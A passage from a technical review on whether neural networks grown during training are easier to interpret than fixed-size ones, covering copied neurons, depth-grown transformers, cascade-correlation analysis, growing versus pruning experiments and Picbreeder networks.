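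Pruning may or may not undo this. If either copy alone keeps the task loss below 0.15, the smallest circuit can leave the other out, so there are two equally good circuits instead of one. Gao and colleagues also rescale the pruned model's final outputs, which can make up for a halved signal, but only if everything the circuit needs has shrunk by the same factor. If a growth step copied only one of two cooperating neurons, dropping a copy changes the balance between the two neurons, so the circuit may need both copies.

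Methods that score neurons can err in the opposite direction. In the earlier copying example, the original neuron contributed 6 to the output, and each of its two copies contributed 3. If the cut-off for joining the circuit is 5, the method would include the original neuron but neither copy. The circuit would look smaller after copying only because the copies were left out.

Copied neurons can also make a network look significantly modular. If we copy c and d in the earlier four-neuron graph and count only the connections from a and b, the best n-cut is still 0.5. But shuffling separates the copies' matching weights, so fewer shuffled networks have an n-cut that low.

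| Neurons fed by a and b | n-cut | Shuffles with an n-cut as low |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (no copies) | 0.5 | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| 4 (two of each) | 0.5 | 6 of 70 (9%) |
| 8 (four of each) | 0.5 | 70 of 12,870 (0.5%) |

By the usual standard of 5%, the last network is significantly modular and the first isn't even close, although both compute the same thing.

### Merging near-identical neurons

Merging exact copies before scoring is easy, but near-copies need a rule that decides when two neurons are similar enough. One workable procedure is:

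1. Record every neuron's activation on a large set of inputs that wasn't used for training.
2. Find pairs in the same layer where one neuron's activation is almost a fixed multiple, s, of the other's.
3. Remove the second neuron and add s times its outgoing weights to those of the first.
4. Keep the merge only if the loss barely rises, both overall and on the inputs where the two neurons differed most.
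5. Repeat until no acceptable pairs are left, then calculate the n-cut and circuit sizes.

For example, the noisy copies described earlier had incoming weights of 2 and 2.01 and outgoing weights of 1.5 each. The second incoming weight is 1.005 times the first, so the merged neuron gets an outgoing weight of 1.5 + 1.005 × 1.5 = 3.0075. For an input of 1, it adds 6.015 to the output, exactly as the pair did. Neurons with many inputs will rarely match this well, which is why the fourth step is necessary.

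Gao and colleagues ran a similar test on the bracket-counting circuit, where two attention layers wrote closely related signals to the same channel. Replacing one signal with a linear function of the other raised the model's loss by 0.0007, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.004. They concluded that the replaced signal was probably redundant, but warned that merging signals can hide superposition.

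A loose rule for merging copies is particularly risky here because it can erase the specialization that growth is supposed to produce. Suppose two copies both respond to French text, but one has also begun to respond to chemical formulas and the other to poetry. If formulas and poems are rare, the copies' activations will be almost perfectly correlated, and a loose rule would merge them. A study should set the rule before looking at the results, try a stricter and a looser version, and apply the same rule to the fixed-size networks. Merging is only for scoring, so the original networks still have to match in size.

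### Telling age groups from modules

Neurons added in the same growth step can form a cluster because they started with similar weights. Suppose a and c are old neurons joined by a line of strength 3, while b and d are new ones joined by a line of strength 1. If the two lines between old and new neurons started at zero and have each grown only to 0.2, dividing the network by age gives an n-cut of 0.4/6.4 + 0.4/2.4, or about 0.23. This network looks more modular than the earlier example, but that may be only because the lines between old and new neurons have had little time to grow.

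Filan and colleagues provide indirect evidence that such a pattern can survive training. Before training, they gave each hidden neuron a random tag, weakened the connections between neurons with different tags, and strengthened those between neurons with the same tag. With two tags, for instance, multiplying different-tag connections by 0.5 and same-tag connections by 1.5 would keep the average strength the same. The tags had nothing to do with the task, yet the fully connected networks finished training more clusterable, with little loss of accuracy.

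Ordinary shuffling doesn't correct for this, because it mixes strong old connections with weak new ones and so destroys the age pattern. A better test is to shuffle only within each kind of connection: old to old, old to new, new to old and new to new. Each shuffled network then has the same age pattern as the real one. If the real network's n-cut is no lower than theirs, age differences in the weights are enough to explain its modularity.

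This test could also lead researchers to dismiss a real effect, since growth might cause old and new neurons to develop different functions. Removing neurons can help show whether this has happened. If removing the new neurons mainly harms one sub-task, and removing equally many old neurons mainly harms another, the age groups are also functional modules. Smaller clusters should be compared with random groups that have the same mix of ages. Otherwise a cluster of old neurons could seem important just because old neurons learned the most useful features first.

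Differences in neuron age may affect circuit measurements even without a visible pattern in the weights. Gao and colleagues found that training sparse models on more text lowered their loss but generally made their circuits larger. Li and Subramani found that in one language model, circuits for different examples of the same task overlapped most early in training and less later. The neurons in a grown network have trained for different lengths of time, so its circuit scores will partly depend on how long ago it last grew. Measuring the scores at several points after the last growth step would show whether a difference from the fixed-size networks lasts.

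## Transformers grown in depth

*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* is the closest existing comparison at the scale of language models. It compares transformers that gained layers during training with one that had all its layers from the start. They all ended with the same architecture and almost the same loss.

### Copying layers into the middle

Each transformer layer reads a list of numbers for every token, called the *residual stream*, and adds an update to it. Because all layers read from and write to the same list, a copied layer can still do something useful elsewhere in the stack.

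*On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (Saunshi, Miryoosefi et al., 2024) introduced the growth method MIDAS. It divides the network into blocks of, say, four layers and inserts a copy of the middle block right after the original. If there are two middle blocks, it copies the earlier one. LIDAS, a variant from *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, copies the four layers around the exact middle, even if they belong to two different blocks.

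The methods differ only when the number of blocks is even. Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026), in *Growing to See*, list which layers each one copies. This is the step from eight layers to twelve, with primes marking the copies and bars separating blocks:

- Before: 0 1 2 3 | 4 5 6 7
- MIDAS: 0 1 2 3 | 0′ 1′ 2′ 3′ | 4 5 6 7
- LIDAS: 0 1 2 3 | 4 5 2′ 3′ | 4′ 5′ 6 7

Both steps change the function the network computes, because the copied layers now act twice. Neither step needs added noise, because the two copies sit at different depths and so receive different inputs and gradients, unlike copied neurons within one layer.

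Each copy sits exactly four places after its original, and every layer after the copy also moves four places later, so a layer's position within its block never changes. In a finished 24-layer network, layers 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 all descend from the first layer of the original four-layer network. Any pattern that repeats every four layers could simply result from this shared origin.

### Equal loss, different abilities

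The study trained models with 360 million parameters (32 layers) on 200 billion tokens, and models with 1.7 billion parameters (24 layers) on 400 billion. The grown models added four layers at a time, and each stage lasted in proportion to its depth. At 1.7 billion parameters, the four-layer stage took about 8,100 of the 200,000 training steps, and the network had its full depth for the last 78,600. The baseline had the grown models' final architecture and training settings.

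These are the results at 1.7 billion parameters:

| | Fixed-size | MIDAS | LIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | 1.96 | 1.97 | 1.96 |
| Math word problems (% correct) | 13.75 | 16.07 | 18.59 |
| The same, after extra training on mathematical text | 23.28 | 24.01 | 24.60 |
| Reasoning primitives (% correct) | 34.84 | 40.88 | 47.34 |

The *reasoning primitives* are small artificial tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence of made-up words or finding c when a = 3, b = 8 and c = a.

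The grown and fixed-size models match very closely in architecture and loss but differ in ability, so some internal differences may exist because the grown models are better at certain tasks. The gap on math word problems shrinks to about one point after the extra mathematical training.

The baseline needed 1.29 times as much computation. This figure counts operations, so it equals the speed-up only if time is proportional to operations. All the models saw the same number of tokens, so they used different amounts of compute. This puts the grown models at a disadvantage in performance, but it could make them either more or less interpretable.

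Each method was run once at 1.7 billion parameters and twice at 360 million. The second seed gives weaker support for the findings than the study suggests. At 360 million parameters, MIDAS scored 28.18 on the reasoning primitives with one seed and 34.08 with the other, a difference as large as its advantage over the baseline at 1.7 billion. On math word problems, LIDAS scored higher than the baseline with the first seed (4.36 against 3.69) and lower with the second (2.59 against 3.11).

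Earlier results make the advantage more credible. Saunshi and colleagues trained MIDAS models with about one, two and eight billion parameters. The eight-billion-parameter MIDAS model scored 43.1 on math word problems, against 34.9 for the fixed-size model, although their losses were nearly equal (1.844 and 1.841). They also tested *gradual stacking*, which grows the network at the same pace but copies the last block onto the end. It never beat the fixed-size model on math word problems, and on one schedule it scored 17.3 against 23.5. Whether growing a network in depth improves its reasoning therefore depends on which layers are copied and where the copies go.

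### Reading out, skipping and moving layers

The "curse of depth" in the study's title is the finding that late layers in ordinary language models do rather little. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped layers one at a time in a 70-billion-parameter model. Skipping a layer in the second half barely affected the computations for later tokens. Those layers still mattered for the current token, where they seemed to refine a prediction the model had mostly made already.

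To see whether growth changes this, the 2025 study first used *early exit*. A small trained adapter converts the residual stream after each layer into the form the output step takes as input, to produce a prediction from that depth. On a variable-assignment task, the fixed-size model's predictions reached their final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models' predictions kept improving until the last layer.

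The second measure was the *depth score* from Csordás and colleagues:

1. Skip one layer for all tokens up to some point in the text.
2. Measure how much the predicted probabilities change for the tokens after that point.
3. Repeat for every layer, then average the layer numbers, weighting each layer by its effect.

If layers 0, 1 and 2 have effects of 3, 2 and 1, the score is (0×3 + 1×2 + 2×1)/6, or about 0.67. If the effects are 1, 2 and 3 instead, the score is about 1.33. At 1.7 billion parameters, both grown models scored higher than the baseline, so more of their important computation happened in later layers. At 360 million, the result depended on the question set, and on one set only MIDAS scored higher than the baseline.

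It is tempting to conclude that using late layers more is what improves reasoning. One of the study's own controls speaks against this. LN-Scaling, a change to how a fixed-size network normalizes its layers' inputs, *lowered* the depth score, yet at 1.7 billion parameters it raised the reasoning primitives from 34.84 to 44.38. That is a larger gain than MIDAS achieved. (It did worse than the baseline on math word problems.)

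Reordering layers showed clearer differences between the models. Swapping two single layers in the middle did little harm to any model. As the swapped groups got larger, the fixed-size model got worse quickly, while the grown models lost relatively little, even with two groups of four layers. With groups of eight from the middle, the fixed-size model fell to chance and the grown models stayed above it.

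Shared ancestry explains part of this. When two neighbouring groups of four layers are swapped, every layer keeps its position within a block, so it replaces a layer with which it shares ancestry. If the blocks were identical, the swap would change nothing. But ancestry can't explain all of it, because the grown models were also more robust to swaps of two layers, which do change those positions.

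Reversing four consecutive layers hurt the grown models much more than swapping did. The damage was greatest when the four layers spanned two blocks. Reversing late layers did fairly little damage to the fixed-size model. In the grown models, the order of layers within a block evidently matters more than the order of the blocks.

Skipping single layers suggests what each position in a block does. In the middle of the grown networks, skipping the second layer of a block often disrupted the next layer most. The third layer depended directly on the output of almost every layer before it; in the study's interpretation, it gathers their results. Attention, which moves information between tokens, contributed least in the first layer of a block and most in the last.

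This cycle appeared at both model sizes. In models grown three or eight layers at a time, similar peaks came at the end of every third or eighth layer, respectively. The growth procedure therefore sets the period of the pattern. This is much stronger evidence that growing a network this way changes its internal organization than the benchmark scores are.

### Late layers matter less in vision models

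Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues ran similar tests on image models. In a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, growth again produced a four-layer cycle. The first layer in each group of four attended broadly across the image, and the third attended to small regions. One model reached full depth at step 35,710 and still had the cycle at step 500,000, although the copied weights had become less similar.

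The other type of model, DINOv3, showed no such cycle. It has a different training objective, but it also grew on a different schedule. It had only 283 of its 125,000 training steps at a depth of four layers, compared with 2,380 of 50,000 for the masked autoencoder, so there may have been hardly any four-layer structure to copy.

Skipping late layers generally did less damage in the grown vision models than in the fixed-size ones, the reverse of the language result. Where the new layers were added might partly explain this. MIDAS and LIDAS keep the layers nearest the output in place after the first growth step, whereas the main masked autoencoder grew by adding copies at the end, so layers that once fed the output ended up in the interior. But DINOv3, which grew with LIDAS, showed a weaker version of the same shift. Growing in depth therefore does not always make a model rely more on its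 late layers.

### Is it growth or copying?

A *looped transformer* runs the same block of layers several times with the same weights. Running four layers six times gives a network 24 layers deep with only four layers' worth of weights. The network doesn't grow during training, so looping shows what repetition can do without growth.

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, compared looped models with an ordinary 24-layer model of about one billion parameters. They also trained a fixed-size model with an added loss term that pulled the weights of neighbouring four-layer blocks towards each other.

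| Model | Perplexity | Math word problems (%) | Reasoning primitives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 separate layers | 7.40 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers, run six times | 8.79 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 24 separate layers, blocks pulled together | 7.38 | 36.4 | 57.2 |

The last row is the most useful because that model had its final architecture from the first step and matched the ordinary model's perplexity, yet it gained about as much on math word problems as MIDAS models do. Its neighbouring blocks ended with a cosine similarity of about 0.98. With the pull at a tenth of that strength, however, the score on math word problems rose only to 31.6 and the score on reasoning primitives fell to 42.5.

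Similar blocks are therefore enough to produce the reasoning advantage without growth. MIDAS models also end training with similar blocks, because the blocks began as copies. Growth might help in other ways, but it isn't needed to explain these results.

Much the same is true of the internal structure. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) ran the tests on two looped models as well as the 1.7-billion-parameter baseline and LIDAS models. Both looped models relied on their late layers more than the baseline did, and both showed the four-layer cycle. Their losses were higher, at 2.12 and 2.05 against 1.96, so this comparison is less well matched.

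Swapping layers only partly distinguished looped models from grown ones. Swapping single layers badly damaged the model that looped all its layers, but a second model, with four unlooped layers at each end and a looped middle, was about as robust as LIDAS. Kapl and colleagues suggest that growing from the middle lets a network keep specialized first and last layers while the middle behaves like a loosened loop.

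Two further controls would separate growth from copying more directly. The first is to grow a network on the same schedule but give each new layer fresh random weights. The second is to start a fixed-size network from six copies of one random four-layer block. If the second network developed the cycle and the first didn't, copying rather than growth order would be responsible.

### Does repetition make a network more legible?

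A network that repeats the same roles across its blocks could have a shorter description. If the same four roles recurred in all six blocks, a researcher would have four roles to explain instead of 24.

Kapl and colleagues provide some evidence that the repetition is functional. They ran a middle block of four layers an extra time, without retraining. On one copying task, this as much as doubled the accuracy of the grown models, while the fixed-size model rarely benefited, as expected if the block carries out a reusable step. Two extra passes usually worked best, and more than two often made the results worse.

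But the roles found so far describe only how much a layer writes and which other layers it depends on, not what it computes. Two layers that both gather earlier results could be gathering quite different information.

Even blocks with identical weights don't necessarily perform identical steps. *Inside the Loop* (2026) found that looped transformers trained to follow a chain of links advanced gradually with each pass, which is easy to interpret. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) found that on a similar task with eight links, looped models could reach the same answer by different routes. One of its models had only six passes, so it couldn't have followed just one link per pass. In a grown network, the blocks' weights can also diverge during training, so their steps may vary more.

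Greater reliance on late layers probably makes a model harder to interpret. In the variable-assignment task, a researcher could explain most of how the fixed-size model reaches its answer from the first 18 layers, but would have to cover all 24 layers to explain the grown models.

It would also help to know whether those layers can be studied one at a time. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, offer a measure of this. If g(h) is the update a layer writes when the residual stream is h, the part of layer j's update that depends on an earlier layer i is

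δ = gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) − gⱼ(h)

Suppose layer j would write 3 on its own but writes 5 after layer i has acted. Then δ is 2, or 40% of what layer j writes. In one ordinary model with 410 million parameters, the typical share for neighbouring layers rose from 35% to 62% during training, and it rose in all seven models that Kim and Lim measured. Fixed-size training thus makes layers more interdependent too. Applying the measure to grown models would show whether their late layers, which contribute heavily, are also more interdependent.

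None of the depth-growth tests measured polysemanticity, clusterability or circuit size. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* uses "computational circuits" to mean groups of layers, not sets of neurons. It also compares the direction of a layer's update with that of the residual stream, and treats a right angle as a sign that the layer is adding a new feature. Csordás and colleagues warn that this reading may fail under superposition, when features overlap.

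The copying procedure makes one neuron-level test unusually easy. Copied layers keep their neurons in the same order, so neuron 300 in layer 5 corresponds to neuron 300 in layers 9 and 13. These neurons can't be merged because they receive different inputs, but a researcher can compare what activates them and what they add to the output. If all three still have the same function, one description covers them all; otherwise, the network's regular layout doesn't make it any shorter to explain.

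## Networks grown neuron by neuron

A network grown one neuron at a time has no repeating blocks, so a reader has to work out separately what each neuron does. Psychologists tried this in the 1990s with cascade-correlation networks, which they used as models of how children learn, to find out what the networks had learned.

### Contribution analysis

In a cascade-correlation network, every input and every hidden unit connects directly to the output. Hidden activity alone therefore gives only part of the picture. Weights alone can mislead too, because a large weight from a nearly silent unit adds very little. Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, combined the two into a *contribution*:

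c = w × a × 2t

Here w is the weight from a unit to the output, a is the unit's activation for one training example, and t is the target, which is either 0.5 or −0.5. The factor 2t is therefore 1 or −1 and only sets the sign. For example, a unit with an activation of 0.4 and a weight of −3 adds −1.2 to the output's sum. Its contribution is +1.2 if the target is −0.5, because it pushes the output in the right direction, and −1.2 if the target is 0.5.

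A network with two inputs, a bias and 15 hidden units has 18 contributions for every example, which is too many to read off a table. Shultz and Elman summarized them with principal components analysis, which finds groups of contributions that rise and fall together across the examples and ranks the groups by how much of the variation they account for.

They trained three networks on each task. In one task, the network received two numbers between 0 and 1 and had to output "yes" if exactly one of them was above a half. In all three networks, the examples fell into four clusters, one for each combination of high and low, although the networks differed in their weights and numbers of hidden units. The hidden units jointly separated the clusters. The hidden unit had a clearer role when networks classified the sum of two digits as greater than, less than or equal to a third number. It mainly separated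 "equal" from "unequal", and didn't need to add the digits because the direct connections can do that.

In *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane changed how the data were prepared. They dropped the factor 2t, because the target isn't available to a network when it computes its output. They also stopped rescaling the contributions to equal variance, because rescaling had removed the effect of the weights. For example, if two units have the same activations but output weights of 10 and 0.1, rescaling makes their contributions identical.

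This made a large difference on the two-spirals problem. Earlier analyses had shown that the networks used the symmetry of the spirals, but not how they distinguished one spiral from the other. In the new analysis of one network, two components together correctly separated all but 22 of the 194 points. Such networks had looked much less interpretable only because of a step in the earlier analysis.

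The results also bear on whether growing a network one neuron at a time gives each neuron its own feature. Cascade-correlation adds hidden units one at a time, but in one network trained on the high-and-low task, three of the six hidden units played a major part in the component that separated "yes" from "no". The components that the researchers could name were combinations of units. This is only indirect evidence about polysemanticity, because a contribution measures a unit's effect on the output, not the range of features it responds to.

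*Network analyses* (Takane, Oshima-Takane and Shultz, 1995) uses graphs to study how a cascade-correlation network learns when to say "me" and "you". Examples in which the child was neither the speaker nor the person addressed were crucial for learning the general rule. What a grown network learns therefore depends heavily on its training examples, so a fair comparison would train the fixed-size network on the same ones.

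None of these three studies analysed a fixed-size network. Sanger, who introduced contribution analysis in 1989, had applied it to a small fixed-size version of NETtalk, a network that converts written English into speech. But that was a different task, and Sanger analysed one output or hidden unit at a time, so we can't tell from these results whether grown networks are easier to interpret.

### An early side-by-side reading

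*Cascade-Correlation as a Model of Representational Redescription* (Brook, 1998) compares a grown and a fixed-size network on the same very small task. Two dolls each have a room with toys, and someone asks one of them to "lend me the ball" or "lend me a ball". The network has to work out which doll the speaker means. "The ball" means the doll whose room has exactly one ball, and "a ball" means the doll whose room has several. The task is based on French, in which the word for "a" can also mean "one", so the network also receives the word's intended meaning.

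The simplest version has only ten examples, eight that follow the rule "choose the room with exactly one" and two exceptions. The cascade-correlation network learned the eight with its direct connections and then added one hidden unit, which handled the exceptions. The fixed-size network had three hidden units and no direct connections. Brook drew the weights of both networks and concluded that they had learned similar solutions, a rule plus an exception. After Brook removed the least relevant hidden unit from the fixed-size network and retrained it, the network got the exceptions wrong.

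This suggests that a task with an obvious structure can lead both kinds of network to much the same solution. But Brook compared the drawings by eye, and the networks differed in size and wiring. In a harder version of the task, the cascade-correlation networks usually added several units during each distinct phase of behaviour, so adding units one at a time evidently doesn't mean that each brings one new ability.

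### Same architecture, different history

Lillo and Cheney provide much better evidence that a network's history matters, though they measured accuracy and not legibility. Their first main experiment used CIFAR-100 and an image classifier with two convolutional layers, followed by a *head* of fully connected layers. Only the head's three hidden layers changed size. The experiment compared three treatments:

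- **Growing** started with a small part of the head and switched on more units in stages. Until then, the dormant units kept their random starting weights.
- **Pruning** started with the whole head and removed the units with the smallest weights in stages. After each removal, it reset the surviving weights to their starting values.
- **Dense** training used the whole head throughout.

Growing and pruning each took five cycles of 40 passes through the data, with no change in size in the last cycle. Lillo and Cheney then reset the weights of each final architecture and trained it again for the same total of 200 passes. The table gives average accuracy in percent over ten seeds. The first column is the share of the head's editable weights in the final network, which may differ from the share of its units.

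| Weights in use | Treatment | Final accuracy | Average over the cycles | Retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Growing | 52.3 | 47.3 | 52.1 |
| 20% | Pruning | 47.9 | 48.5 | 52.1 |
| 30% | Growing | 53.3 | 47.9 | 51.6 |
| 30% | Pruning | 49.5 | 48.7 | 51.6 |
| 40% | Growing | 53.6 | 48.3 | 50.8 |
| 40% | Pruning | 50.0 | 48.9 | 51.2 |
| 50% | Growing | 54.3 | 49.0 | 50.3 |
| 50% | Pruning | 50.2 | 49.0 | 50.3 |
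| 100% | Dense | 49.7 | 48.1 | 49.7 |

The paper's abstract describes growing as weaker over the course of training, while its first figure shows growing ahead, because the two use different measures. Growing always had the higher final accuracy, but its average accuracy over the cycles was lower at 20–40% and equal at 50%. This average disadvantages growing because a grown network is small in the early cycles. In a similar experiment on another network, the growing head had 38% of its units active on average, compared with 65% for the pruned head.

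Retraining the grown architecture with all its units and connections available from the first step separates the effect of the architecture from the effect of growing it. Accuracy at 50% fell from 54.3 to 50.3, and the retrained grown and pruned architectures were statistically indistinguishable. If the advantage had come from the architecture, retraining should have preserved it, so the four lost points must have come from how the grown network trained.

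Lillo and Cheney don't establish which part of that history helped. Smaller heads did better when trained from scratch, so starting with a small head may be part of the explanation. The lead over pruning is harder to interpret because the pruning method repeatedly resets the network's weights. Removing those resets barely changed final accuracy in a control experiment, but that experiment used a different type of network.

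The grown network at 20% and its retrained counterpart are probably the most useful pair for research on legibility, because they have the same architecture and almost the same accuracy (52.3 and 52.1). At 50%, any difference in legibility could be due to the four-point gap in accuracy.

The effect may also depend on the difficulty of the task. Lillo and Cheney found no consistent difference between growing, pruning and dense training in small fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. So a small test that finds no effect of growth wouldn't rule out an effect in larger networks.

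### Active units with weak gradients

Lillo and Cheney also compared newly added units with older ones. Immediately after insertion, the new units were about as active as the old ones, or more so. But their gradients were much smaller and stayed smaller as training continued.

One likely reason is that their outgoing weights are still small, which weakens the gradients of their incoming weights, as with other new neurons. A new neuron may therefore keep responding to the same inputs that activated it when its weights were random.

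Such a unit could easily mislead a researcher. It is active, so a search for unused neurons wouldn't find it, but what it responds to may have little to do with the task. The selection rule could make this worse, because by default Lillo and Cheney switch on the dormant units that would be active most often, and a unit that responds to many inputs is less likely to detect one specific feature.

The rule doesn't explain the weak gradients, however, because they persisted when Lillo and Cheney chose units by their gradients instead. Final accuracy at 50% was also practically the same (54.1 against 54.3). They also tried larger updates for new units, optimizer state copied from an old unit, copies of existing units, and an activation function with a non-zero slope for negative inputs.

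Across these remedies, networks whose new units had stronger early gradients tended to have lower final accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.62). The new activation function strengthened the gradients but lowered accuracy by about four percentage points in a second type of network, although that network adapted better when the labels changed. A study of legibility would therefore have to treat each remedy as a separate growth method.

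### Representations after growth

The second type of network was a *residual network*, an image classifier in which each block adds an update to the signal it receives. Its units are *channels*, each applying one filter across the whole image. Lillo and Cheney let either the head or one or more of the three residual stages change size. Here, 50% means half of the units or channels in each editable part.

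They then examined the output of the last residual stage, which consists of 64 numbers per image after averaging over positions. One measure was the *effective rank*, which indicates how evenly the variation between images is spread over different directions:

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ) / r

Here pᵢ is the share of the variance that lies along direction i, and r is the largest possible number of directions. If two neurons vary independently and each has a variance of 1, the shares are 0.5 and 0.5, and the effective rank is 2/2 = 1. If their variances are instead 9 and 1, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and the effective rank is 1.38/2, or about 0.69.

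The other main measure was *probe accuracy*. Lillo and Cheney kept the network's weights fixed, trained a linear classifier to predict the image class from the 64 numbers, and measured how often it was right.

| At 50% (dense: full size) | Network's own accuracy (%) | Effective rank | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 63.1 | 0.588 | 55.1 |
| Growing, head only | 61.2 | 0.516 | 57.0 |
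| Growing, all residual stages | 58.5 | 0.405 | 45.4 |
| Pruning, all residual stages | 58.0 | 0.528 | 50.5 |

The last two rows are the most informative because those networks have the same number of active channels and nearly the same accuracy. The grown network's variation is equivalent to about 26 equally used directions, compared with 34 for the pruned one, and the image classes are harder to read from it. An appendix table gives slightly different values (0.403 against 0.509, and 45.2% against 49.7%) but the same ranking. Growing and pruning can therefore produce networks that match in size and accuracy but have different representations.

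Growing only the head, by contrast, raised probe accuracy above that of the dense network, even though effective rank fell. The probe reads the signal before it reaches the head, so growing the head changed what the earlier layers learned. A small head can do less processing, so the earlier layers may have learned to make the classes easier to separate. But the dense network's head was twice as large, so this comparison can't distinguish the effect of growth from that of head size.

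Effective rank doesn't measure legibility, as the two-neuron example shows. Suppose each neuron responds to one feature and both have a variance of 1. Tripling the first neuron's activations raises its variance to 9 and lowers the effective rank from 1 to 0.69, but both neurons are still monosemantic. Rotating the original representation by 45 degrees makes both neurons polysemantic but leaves the effective rank at 1. A low value could mean that a network represents fewer features or packs many features into a few directions.

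Probe accuracy is a somewhat closer measure of legibility, since it shows how easily a simple tool can extract one kind of information. But it doesn't identify which neurons carry that information or what else they do, so a layer full of polysemantic neurons could still have high probe accuracy.

Lillo and Cheney also tested how quickly the networks could learn the same images with the class labels swapped. The results depended on where the network grew. When only the head grew, the grown network reached about 25% accuracy after 500 steps, compared with 19% for the dense network and 16% for the pruned one, but all three ended near 51%. When growth occurred throughout the residual stages, the grown network ended at 41.9%, compared with 46.2% for the pruned network and 51.3% for the dense one.

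The comparison still lacks representation measures for the most relevant control, a network with the grown architecture trained from scratch. The pruned network has its own unusual training history, and the dense one is larger. Lillo and Cheney retrained the grown residual architecture from scratch, and it reached 59.2%, close to the grown network's 58.5%, but they measured representations at the end of growing or pruning, not after retraining. Applying the same measures to the retrained networks, along with tests of polysemanticity and circuit size, would come much closer to isolating the effect of growth order.

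### Growing a network by adding modules

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks*, added neurons in groups instead of one at a time. They used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry information forward. The task was to determine whether the last N binary digits contained an odd number of ones. For example, 1, 0, 1 contains two ones, so the answer for N = 3 is "no".

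The grown network started with one module of 5 to 20 neurons, trained for N = 2. For each increase in N, Hamidi and colleagues:

1. froze the existing modules;
2. added a new module with weights copied from the last one;
3. connected it to the input sequence and to the previous module;
4. trained it, with its own output, for the new value of N.

They compared these networks with ordinary recurrent networks that had a similar number of trainable weights at N = 30. The ordinary networks learned the same series of tasks but kept a fixed group of neurons. The modular networks solved longer sequences for a given number of weights, and one reached N = 200 before the researchers stopped it. They were also more robust to random changes to their connections, but less robust to changes in the settings that control how quickly each neuron responds.

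These networks are easy to interpret in one respect, since anyone who knows the design knows which module handles which N. But that modularity comes from the wiring rather than from growth. The comparison also changed several things at once, including the wiring, growth schedule, copying and freezing. To isolate the effect of growth, one could train the same chain with every module present from the first step.

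A researcher also can't fully understand each module in isolation. Noise in the connections between modules did more harm than noise within them, and it hurt the later modules most because errors built up along the chain. The module for N = 30 comes after 28 others, so a full account of how it gets its answer may have to include all of them.

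## Evolved and gradient-trained networks that draw the same picture

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw visually identical pictures of a skull. Evolution built up one network from a small start, and gradient descent trained the other at a fixed size. In these networks, a single picture shows everything a neuron does, so there is no need to guess from a sample of inputs, as there usually is. These pictures show that the two networks' neurons are very different. This is the most striking contrast in legibility between a grown and a fixed-size network with the same output, but growth is only one of several differences between the two.

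### How Picbreeder grew its pictures

A *compositional pattern-producing network* (CPPN) computes a pixel's colour from its position. Its inputs are the pixel's coordinates x and y, its distance from the centre and a constant, and its outputs are hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces one image. Recording a hidden neuron's activation at every pixel produces another, which shows how the neuron responds to every input in the task. Researchers therefore can't miss a second feature the neuron responds to because they left some inputs untested.

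The neurons apply various functions, including sine waves and bell curves. A bell curve has the same height at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, so a neuron that applies one to x alone produces a pattern that is symmetric between left and right. A later neuron whose inputs are all symmetric also produces a symmetric pattern.

The skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred such images:

1. The site showed 15 images, each drawn by its own network.
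2. The visitor picked one or more of them.
3. An algorithm called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) made the next 15 by changing weights, adding neurons or connections, or combining the chosen networks.
4. The visitor carried on or published the result, and other visitors could continue from there.

NEAT starts with small networks and adds to them over many generations, so the networks it produces are grown. Its growth steps usually change the function the network computes. For example, if a connection carries a value of 1 and NEAT inserts a sine neuron into it, the value becomes 0.84 even if the weights on either side are both 1. These changes are useful in Picbreeder, where visitors need altered images to choose from.

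### Converting the evolved network into layers

Kumar and colleagues first tried to train the skull network's original wiring by gradient descent, starting from new random weights. All three runs got stuck and failed to reproduce the skull. The wiring is sparse and irregular, with connections that skip over layers, so they converted it into ordinary layers. They call this *layerization*:

1. Sort the neurons into layers so that each one comes after the neurons it reads.
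2. Where a connection skips layers, add neurons that pass its value along unchanged. A connection from layer 2 to layer 7 needs one in each of layers 3 to 6.
3. Allow connections between all neurons in neighbouring layers, with a weight of 0 wherever the evolved network had none.

The converted network computes exactly the same function as the original. The fixed-size network has the same layers and activation functions but started from random weights. After 100,000 training steps on all 256 × 256 pixels of the evolved image, it produced a skull that looks the same.

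The two networks match in architecture, but the converted skull network contains only 24 different neuron pictures, and its other neurons repeat earlier ones. Gradient descent was free to use every neuron and every weight. Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits in sparse language models than in dense ones, so part of the difference in legibility here may come from how many parts each network uses.

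### What the neurons show

In the evolved skull network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones. Separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the skull doesn't become symmetric until the output layer. Neurons in the earlier layers show irregular patches, many with fine patterns that look nothing like a skull.

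Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the image. In the evolved network, one weight changes how far the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, such changes produce meaningless distortions. They found the same contrast in a butterfly and an apple. The trained butterfly network encodes the two wings separately. One weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem around the top of the apple, whereas in the trained one, weights that change the apple's size also change its stem.

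They call the trained network's organization a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate mechanisms handle what could be treated as one regularity, and entangled because mechanisms that should be independent affect each other. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent aspects separate.

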